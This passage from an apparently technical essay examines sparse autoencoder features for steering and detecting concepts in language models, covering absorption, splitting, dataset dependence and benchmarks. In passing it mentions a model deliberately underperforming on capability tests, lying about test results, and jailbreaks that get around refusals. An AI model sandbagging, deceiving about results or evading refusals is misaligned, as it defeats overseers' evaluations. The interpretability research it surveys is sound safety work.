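Broad concepts that matter for alignment, such as deception and flattery, are common in fiction and news, and Templeton and colleagues found features for them. But a developer may need a feature for something narrower, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test of its own abilities. Web text probably mentions that far less often than it mentions lying, and if it came up only once in a billion tokens, none of the three SAEs would be likely to have a feature for it.

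One reply is that several common features can represent a rare concept together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could represent with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. Similarly, features for deception, examinations and AI systems might together represent a model that fails a test on purpose. So a missing feature doesn't mean that the reconstruction has lost the concept.

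This helps less for steering than for reconstruction. Setting all three features to zero would also remove honest discussion of examinations and every mention of AI. A developer could limit the intervention to cases where all three are active at once, which might work, but only if each feature detects its concept reliably. The reply also assumes that the model builds the rare concept out of the common ones. If the model has a separate direction for the rare concept, the common features capture only the part of that direction that overlaps with theirs, and the rest stays in the reconstruction error.

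### Splitting

A larger dictionary also divides concepts that a smaller one represented with a single feature, which is called *feature splitting*. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their SAE with 1 million features. The 4-million-feature SAE had two more specific features in its place, and the 34-million-feature SAE had eleven. Larger dictionaries add new concepts too. For example, the two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest SAE.

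Splitting does little harm when amplifying a concept. Features split from the same parent point in similar directions, so a push along one is also a push along the others. If a San Francisco feature has split, amplifying one of the resulting features may skew the output towards one aspect of the city, but the output should still be about San Francisco.

Suppression is harder, because clamping a feature to zero has no effect on tokens where only its siblings are active. To remove the concept of San Francisco, a developer would have to find all eleven features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 200 SAEs, makes a similar point about evaluation. Steering a few important features can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, so successful steering doesn't show that the developer has found them all. Zeroing features is a stricter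 test, because the concept disappears only if the developer has missed none.

A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by using a smaller SAE, which is more likely to have one broad feature. Some splits are also easy to spot. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one feature for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lower-case l. Anyone looking for "starts with L" would find both, and might prefer to have them separate.

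### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues were more worried about a kind of splitting they called *feature absorption*, in which the general feature remains but fails to activate on some examples of its concept. It arises when one concept implies another. For example, if a word is "short", it starts with S. The SAE can use fewer active features by building the general concept into the specific feature and leaving the general feature at zero whenever the specific one is active.

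Training with an L1 penalty favours absorption because one feature can then represent both concepts with a smaller penalty. Let $p$ be the direction of the general concept and $c$ the direction of the specific one, perpendicular and both of length 1. A token with both concepts has the activation $x = p + c$. An SAE with a separate feature for each concept needs both active at level 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2. If the specific feature instead has the direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct $x$ perfectly on its own at level $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption still helps it by freeing one of its $k$ active features to represent something else.

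Chanin and colleagues saw this when they trained an SAE on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that a specific concept occurred only with a more general one, the general concept's feature stopped activating on tokens that had both, and the decoder direction of the specific concept's feature became a mixture of both concepts' directions.

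They then looked for the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, using published SAEs and the task of naming a word's first letter, which has clear right answers. They trained a linear classifier for each letter to find out what the model represented, then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each classifier. One SAE had a feature that looked like a good detector of words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how many S-words it catches with how rarely it responds to other words, was 0.81 out of 1. But it stayed at zero on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. That feature's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the classifier as the S feature's, but it was about five times as active as the S feature usually is, so it contributed about as much "starts with S" to the activation.

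To check that this contribution mattered, the team set the "short" feature to zero and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right letter. This feature had by far the largest effect of any. When they repeated the test after removing the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, the effect disappeared. So the model had been getting the first letter from a feature whose label suggested it was about the word "short".

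The calculation above also shows what absorption does to steering. Because the general feature still points along $p$, amplifying it works normally. Clamping it to zero on a token with both concepts does nothing:

$$x' = x + (0 - 0)\,p = p + c$$

The general concept remains at full strength. Clamping the specific feature to zero removes both concepts, and amplifying it by $\alpha$ also raises the general concept by $0.71\alpha$. Subtracting a fixed multiple of $p$ at every token would avoid relying on the silent feature but, as usual, would degrade unrelated text.

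Suppose an SAE's deception feature doesn't activate on lies about test results because a narrower feature has absorbed them. Clamping the deception feature to zero might make a model more honest across a broad set of prompts but no less likely to lie about its test results. The developer couldn't tell this from the feature's label, because people write labels from passages where the feature is active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that Gemma 2 features for whether a question has an answer carried over inconsistently from one domain to another. Absorption is one possible explanation.

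Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. A larger dictionary may therefore find more concepts, while its features for general concepts miss more of the cases they should cover. The researchers think their measure underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main features do not activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes over.

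Changing an SAE's design can reduce absorption. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, *Matryoshka* SAEs did best. These contain nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones must reconstruct the activation on their own, which discourages the SAE from moving general concepts into specific features. They reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs, but their advantage on tests of how cleanly an SAE separates concepts grew with dictionary size. A later comparison on GPT-2 was less encouraging. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) measured absorption in ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and colours. It averaged 46% for a Matryoshka SAE, compared with 53% and 55% for two standard designs.

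### Concepts with more than one dimension

So far each concept has had a single direction. Some concepts have more, such as the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. Researchers call such a concept a *feature manifold*. Two perpendicular axes are enough to describe every point on a circle. Since SAE features can't be negative, an SAE could represent the circle with four features, one for each end of each axis.

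Training tends to produce more than four features, for the same reason that it produces absorption. On a circle of radius 1, a point halfway between two axes has an L1 penalty of 1.41 if the SAE represents it with both axes' features, and 1 if it has its own feature. If only one feature may be active at a time, the number needed depends on the accuracy required. With $N$ evenly spaced directions, the worst-placed point is $\sin(\pi/N)$ from the nearest one, so keeping the error within 10% takes 32 features and keeping it within 1% takes 315. The number grows faster for concepts with more dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that with one active feature it rises at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $d$ is the number of dimensions.

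Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether a few common manifolds could use up a growing dictionary. In their model, the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving a manifold $n$ features reduces its loss to $n^{-\beta}$. One more feature on a common manifold then saves an amount proportional to $n^{-(1+\beta)}$, while a feature for a new concept saves about $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Training should add features wherever they save more. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, most of them go to manifolds, and the number of concepts discovered by a dictionary of size $N$ grows only as

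$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 6.8 times as many concepts. The effect can be much bigger. In one simulation, only the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were single directions, yet an SAE with 100 million features found 3 million concepts. The other 97 million or so features all described the manifold in ever finer detail.

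Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Some of their experiments suggest they may not. When they trained SAEs on artificial points that varied in their distance from the centre as well as their angle, extra features soon stopped helping, so training would not favour adding more. If manifolds in language models look like that, they may not be a problem for scaling. For now, this possibility is only a reason to doubt that coverage grows in step with dictionary size.

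The evidence that the splitting itself happens is better. Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 features in an SAE for Mistral 7B that responded to the names of the twelve months. They propose an SAE that replaces single directions with groups of directions, six in their GPT-2 version. In GPT-2, this cut average absorption across the ten families to 24%, but it also lowered loss recovered from about 99.6% to 98.7% and made the units somewhat harder to describe in words.

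They also steered Mistral 7B with whole groups. Adding a vector from the month group raised the probability that the next word was a month from 5.6% to 78.7%. On prompts where a month was likely, removing the activation's component in the group's directions lowered the probability from 86.1% to 40.9%. Control vectors had little effect in either case. Adding the concept worked very well, but removing it only about halved the probability of a month, even though this method, unlike clamping a feature to zero, doesn't depend on the encoder's activation levels. Some of the information about months was presumably outside the group.

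### The cost of a complete dictionary

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. They estimated that finding every feature in all layers would take much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet did. They called this untenable and said the field needed much more efficient methods.

The compute for training an SAE is proportional to the number of features times the number of training tokens. If the SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, rarer concepts require proportionally more tokens, so the compute grows with the square of the dictionary size. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would multiply the compute for a single layer by about 7,000. An SAE for Mistral 7B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, also needs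 4,096 encoder weights and 4,096 decoder weights for each feature. With a billion features, it would have about 8 trillion weights, over a thousand times as many as Mistral 7B itself.

At ordinary sizes, running the language model takes longer than training the SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi found that collecting Mistral 7B's activations for a million tokens took about 25 times as long as training their autoencoder on them. Using less data would shorten this step, and the SAE for Qwen3-8B recovered almost as much loss with a hundredth of the data. But an SAE trained this way gets only a hundredth of the examples of each rare concept. If it failed to learn features for those concepts, the loss score would barely change, because it is an average over all text.

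### Choosing the training data

Another option, which takes less compute than enlarging the dictionary, is to train the SAE on data where the concept is more common. Refusals are more common in chat than in web text, so an SAE trained on chat should be more likely to have a feature for them. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tested this on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The team trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on 400 million tokens, one on web text and the other on chat. Their target was a contrastive vector for refusal, computed from harmful and harmless requests.

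It took more than 32 features from the web SAE to match this vector better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. The web SAE's closest feature responded to harmful subjects in general, such as bombs and terrorists, rather than specifically to requests the model would refuse. Yet on chat text the web SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 81% for the chat SAE. Someone who compared only reconstruction would have seen a modest difference and missed that the web SAE lacked a proper refusal feature.

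The choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on chat text with activations from the base model, the version before chat tuning, reconstructed the refusal vector better than one trained on web text with activations from the chat model. Anthropic trained the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs without chat dialogues, so they may well lack features for some of what the model does as an assistant.

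The same approach works for specialist subjects. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers alone. These SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance than general SAEs of the same size and learned features as specific as one for infectious mononucleosis. The linear part of the error also shrank, as expected if they had found directions that the general SAEs missed.

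Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, needed even less data. They began with 9,200 tokens of physics text, retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar material from a web collection, and used it to fine-tune an existing SAE with about 16,000 features. The result covered many more rare physics terms than the same SAE fine-tuned on general web text, and each of their experiments took under 12 hours on four graphics processors. They also tried replacing the average loss over $N$ examples with

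$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t \mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on example $i$. When $t$ is close to zero this is the ordinary average, and when $t$ is large it approaches the loss on the worst example, so the SAE can no longer neglect rare concepts. According to Muhamed and colleagues, features trained this way detect more but give less fine-grained control, which is an awkward trade for anyone who wants to steer with them.

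These methods look like the most practical way to find features for rare concepts, but they lose part of an SAE's promised advantage, which is discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. To train an SAE on a narrow domain, the developer must already know which domain the unwanted behaviour belongs to and have at least a few examples of the text. A contrastive vector requires more, because the developer must name the concept and sort examples by whether they contain it.

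Better data may not be enough either. In a research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 SAEs on chat data and looked for a feature that detected harmful intent in a user's request, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Fine-tuning clearly improved the best single feature, but that feature still did worse than a linear classifier trained directly on the activations, which was almost perfect even on kinds of jailbreak not included in its training data. Combining five or more features closed most of the gap. A classifier trained on the SAE's full reconstruction lost only about 0.04 to 0.05 on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, so the reconstruction kept most of the information, but no single feature held all of it.

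In a discussion of these results, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that classifiers built from a few features are a poor test of whether an SAE has found all of a model's concepts. Even a perfect SAE, Marks argued, might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary ones. That's a fair objection to judging SAEs by classifier accuracy, but it doesn't help a developer who wants a single feature for harmful intent to clamp. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept or whether Gemma has no single concept of harmful intent. If Gemma has no such concept, the classifier was combining many other concepts, and a dictionary of any size shouldn't be expected to contain the feature.

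## Whether learned features are the model's own units

Even when an SAE feature has the right label, the model may not use it. A feature is *interpretable* if people can describe when it is active and the description holds up on new text. The model uses the feature only if later layers use its direction in their computations. Steering depends on this, because adding a vector that later layers don't use has no effect. If the vector combines several directions that those layers use, adding it changes several things at once.

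Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random parameters. The features scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests as features from trained models, so a good score doesn't show that a feature is one of the model's own units. This is probably because a random network still turns similar text into similar activations, which lets an SAE pick up patterns in the text. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the labelling procedure. That seems fair, since a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe whether or not the model uses it.

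### What the training loss leaves open

The SAE's loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparse activity, and several different dictionaries can do well on both. Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, $p$ for French and $c$ for legal language. Suppose also that all the French in the SAE's training text is legal, and all the legal text is French. Every activation that contains either concept is $p + c$. As with absorption, a single feature along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ has a smaller L1 penalty than two separate ones, so training favours the merged feature, and more text of the same kind would not separate the two concepts.

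The model may use $p$ and $c$ separately, because it learned from more varied text than the autoencoder did. For example, one later layer might read $p$ to choose French words while another reads $c$ to choose legal phrases. Raising the merged feature by $\alpha$ raises both readings by $0.71\alpha$, so a developer who wanted only French would also get legal phrases.

An SAE can merge concepts into one feature even when the concepts vary independently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with room for nine features can learn one for each combination, which is sparser because only one is active at a time. The larger SAE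 then has no separate features for the individual colours and shapes.

### The sanity checks of February 2026

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a true direction as matched if its cosine similarity with the closest decoder direction was above 0.8.

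When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. (BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a batch of tokens at once.) In a more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

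These percentages probably don't carry over to real models. The experiment had 20 directions active in 100 dimensions, which is much more crowded than in the SAEs that the same team trained on Gemma 2 2B, where a typical setting was 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions. On the other hand, real concepts often occur together, which makes merging more likely, while the artificial ones occurred independently. The experiment does show that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing nearly all the true directions. The variance explained by the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, at least 65%, is therefore weak evidence about whether their features are Claude's own units.

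For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether ordinary SAEs do better than SAEs that are partly random. They made three handicapped versions:

- a *frozen decoder*, whose directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns;
- a *frozen encoder*, whose weights stay random while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn;
- a *soft-frozen decoder*, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

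They trained all of these on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The paper summarises the outcome by saying that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detection of concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, the last two baseline scores come from different baselines. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma are more mixed:

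| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Concept detection, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Across all the models and layers, Korznikov and colleagues compared a trained SAE with a frozen one 30 times on each measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 for concept detection and 20 for causal editing. So training clearly helps, but the improvement over a largely random dictionary is often small.

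Causal editing is the measure closest to steering. The test copies feature activations from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then averages scores for whether the model now places Paris in Japan and whether it still gives French as the language spoken there. An edit that did nothing would fail the first and pass the second, averaging about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore barely better than no edit, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is a real effect. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, trained ones included, so the test was of little use there for distinguishing good SAEs from bad ones.

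The soft-frozen decoder did as well as the trained one, but its directions can still move substantially toward a concept during training. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a random starting direction $r$ at right angles to a concept $c$ can become $0.8r + 0.6c$. That may be enough for an edit that uses many features at once, because their random parts partly cancel. But a developer who steered with only one such feature would push harder along $r$ than along $c$.

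Ordinary SAEs may have a milder form of this problem. The team checked the decoder directions of a normal JumpReLU SAE after 10% of its training, when it already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. Most directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their random starting values. If much of that similarity lasts to the end of training, steering with a feature adds noise along with the concept.

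Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the same baselines and report the gap on each measure. Chanin, an SAE researcher, reached a compatible conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the SAEBench test suite. The audit found that two of the suite's measures should not be used at all and that the others are noisier and worse at distinguishing between SAEs than the field had assumed. Both papers allow that SAEs may be better than their test results can show.

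### Different starting points

If an SAE's features are the model's own units, training the SAE again should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner feature. Two SAEs for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their 32,000 features. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%.

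Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Overlap rose with longer training and fell as the dictionary grew. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features with each other than TopK SAEs did.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the model was different and partly because only the decoder directions had to match. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%.

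The unstable features mattered less. They tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones were rarer. They were not arbitrary, though, since the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space but divided it differently.

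The team reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true directions were spread across the whole space and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the first 80 in almost every run. In the plane, many sets of directions reconstruct the activations about equally well. A given feature there reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

Stability across training runs also distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random parameters, the features still got good interpretability scores, but few of them reappeared from one run to the next. A developer could therefore train several SAEs and steer only with features that recur across them. This would remove features that depend on an SAE's starting weights, but not merged features like the one for French contracts, because the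 same training text would favor the same merges in every run.

### Different dictionary sizes

The features might stop changing once the dictionary is large enough. Leask and colleagues tested this by asking whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. They compared GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features, along with two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

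Their first method, *stitching*, inserts a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE lacked information that the feature carries. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Both happened often, so smaller SAEs are incomplete, and larger ones use part of their extra capacity to represent information the smaller ones already captured.

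Their second method tests whether features can be divided. They took the 49,152 decoder directions of one SAE and trained another SAE, a *meta-SAE*, to rebuild each one from about four of 2,304 more basic directions. The feature for Albert Einstein split into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check whether such breakdowns made sense, they gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The basic directions also resembled the features of an ordinary small SAE.

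The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein feature may well contain something specific to Einstein that the parts leave out. Still, amplifying it would probably also push the model towards Germany and physics. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct in general, and they recommend trying several and keeping the one that suits the task.

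### Whether a steering direction has to be unique

A developer who only wants to steer a model does not need features that are the model's own units. Leask and colleagues say that SAEs may be useful even if they don't find canonical units, and Paulo and Belrose call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Contrastive vectors often work, though nobody claims they are the model's own units. Amplification needs only a direction that overlaps with the concept, so two SAEs might offer different directions that work equally well, and the developer could use either.

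This is a good argument for amplifying a concept, provided that someone has tested the particular feature. Even then, it has limits. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that a feature can matter to the output without pushing it the same way in every context. The argument also doesn't justify trusting a feature because of its label. If features were the model's own units, a developer could expect a well-labelled one to work in situations nobody had tried. Without that assurance, the evidence covers only the tests the feature has passed. After a model update, the developer may have to retrain the SAE, might not get the same feature back, and would have to repeat the tests.

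Removing a concept depends more on having the right units, because absorption or merging can leave part of the concept in features with other labels.

### Detection as a practical test

Researchers can test whether SAE features are good for anything that simpler methods can't do without settling whether they are the model's true units. Detection is a natural test because, if features correspond to the model's concepts, a classifier that uses a few relevant ones should learn from little data and ignore accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had run on the front page. They compared classifiers built on up to 128 SAE features with five standard methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

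For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on a validation set, first from the standard methods alone and then with the SAE classifiers included, and compared the two choices on fresh test data. They did this instead of just counting wins because, among many SAEs, one will beat the standard methods on some task by luck. With plenty of training data, they ended up choosing an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

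They had expected this because an SAE discards some information, so they tested harder conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half the examples. SAE classifiers brought no average improvement in any of these conditions. When the test data differed in kind from the training data, for instance because it was in another language, SAE classifiers often did worse than plain logistic regression.

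Some apparent successes of SAE classifiers disappeared when standard classifiers could use the same tokens. Kantamneni and Engels report in a post about the work that SAE classifiers beat standard ones on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token of a text. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifiers used every token, then fell to 8.7% when the standard classifiers did too.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar result when they searched for a harmful-intent feature, a task that matters directly for safety. To make surface cues unreliable, they turned some alarming requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. Classifiers with about 20 SAE features fitted the training prompts well but lost accuracy on unfamiliar jailbreaks and disguises, while a plain linear classifier stayed accurate. The team had expected the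 classifiers built on a few meaningful features to generalize better.

These experiments test only the encoder, so a feature that detects harmful intent poorly could still steer well. But the results are evidence against the idea that SAEs have found the model's own concepts, which was the main reason to trust a feature without testing it.

### DeepMind's change of priorities and the case for SAEs

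In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give basic SAE research lower priority. The detection result alone would not have persuaded them, but other groups had reported similar failures in steering and in removing dangerous knowledge, and the few clear successes were on rather artificial tasks. They argued that if SAEs were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find uses where they beat simpler methods. They also suspected that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. They still expected SAEs to remain good for investigating unexplained behaviour.

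The team planned to shift to comparing different versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. But it kept making SAEs. Later in 2025, Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, who had both worked on the March results, helped release the Gemma Scope 2 collection.

Marks replied that interpretability researchers had often picked applications where their methods had little chance of beating the alternatives. The most widely accepted use for SAEs is discovery. For example, while building their dataset, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. They fixed the data, which helped the plain classifier too. Kantamneni and Engels found that ordinary classifiers could reveal similar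 flaws, though with more effort.

Even if SAEs can discover unwanted concepts, that would not by itself justify steering with their features, because a developer can then collect examples of the concept and build a contrastive vector. Feature steering has a clearer advantage when no examples isolate the concept. One participant in the discussion with Marks described a model that gives users the answer they believe is correct, when it should give the answer it believes itself. It may be very hard to write prompts that separate these two behaviors, but a person reading feature labels might be able to identify the wrong mechanism and remove it.

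The same participant had helped do something similar with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. Removing the gender features worked without any data that separated gender from profession. The success seemed less impressive later, when simply deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Another participant doubted that the problem would often come up in practice, because a developer willing to put as much effort into collecting data as into training an SAE could probably find examples that separate the two.

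## What a feature detects and what it causes

Developers usually have only a feature's label to guide them when choosing what to steer with. The label describes the text that activates the feature, but the effect of steering depends on what later layers do with the feature's decoder direction. That effect can differ from what the label describes even if the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, because the training loss does not involve the model's output.

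For a small push along $d_j$, the log-probability of some output $y$ changes by roughly

$$\log p(y \mid x + \alpha d_j) - \log p(y \mid x) \approx \alpha\, g_y \cdot d_j$$

The gradient $g_y$ is a vector that describes how fast $\log p(y)$ rises as the activation moves in each direction. SAE training never computes it.

What a feature detects can differ from what it causes, partly because a language model predicts the next token. When the model reads the word "primary", its activation represents that word, and later layers use this to predict what follows. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2. A feature in layer 8 is most active on forms of "primary". When the model continues a sentence that begins "She saw a", adding a little of the feature's direction has no visible effect, a medium amount introduces a teacher, and a large amount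 makes the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". Adding the direction of another feature, in layer 22, makes the model write about a girl's messy hair, although the words that activate that feature most strongly are not forms of "hair".

### The AxBench result

In January 2025, *AxBench* ran a large-scale test of how well feature labels predict effects. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts were machine-written feature labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. Every concept therefore came with a feature, so a low score could not be due to the SAE lacking one.

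For each concept, the team steered the model while it answered ten ordinary instructions, at 14 different strengths. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the other five. A language model acting as judge gave each reply a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($l$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

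$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/l}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, whereas a reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A good answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores 0, as does a reply that only repeats the concept's name.

The rival methods were trained on 144 short examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the team placed that instruction before the user's request. The team also tested how well each method could detect the concept in a passage. The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

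| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit to the activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added parameters) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and to steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
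| Direction from a linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE features. Contrastive vectors did only slightly better than SAE features, winning 59% of direct comparisons on the same concept, counting a tie as half a win.

SAE features may have a low steering score because their labels are wrong about what activates them, or because a label can be right about that without describing the feature's effect. The detection score of 0.695 suggests that many labels were wrong about activation, and the paper acknowledges that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. But choosing the feature that best detected each concept raised the detection score to 0.917 without improving steering. The linear classifier detected concepts almost as well as any method but had the lowest steering score in the table. ReFT-r1 did well on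 both measures because its training directly raises the probability of replies that contain the concept.

These results can be reconciled with Anthropic's small comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, where features usually steered better than contrastive vectors. A feature already known to work can beat a contrastive vector made from a handful of examples, even though a typical labelled feature loses to a vector made from 144.

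### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues argued that *AxBench* had mostly steered with the wrong features. To separate features that detect from features that steer, they began with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step directly to a decoder direction. This scores every token in the vocabulary, and the top 20 form a list $\ell$ of the tokens the direction most directly promotes.

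The *input score* measures how far this list matches the text that activates the feature. For each of 20 to 100 sentences, they took the token on which the feature was most active. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, then

$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The *output score* measures whether steering really promotes the listed tokens. They amplified the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and found the token in $\ell$ that the model ranked highest. With $r$ for that token's rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary,

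$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{unsteered}}$$

The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

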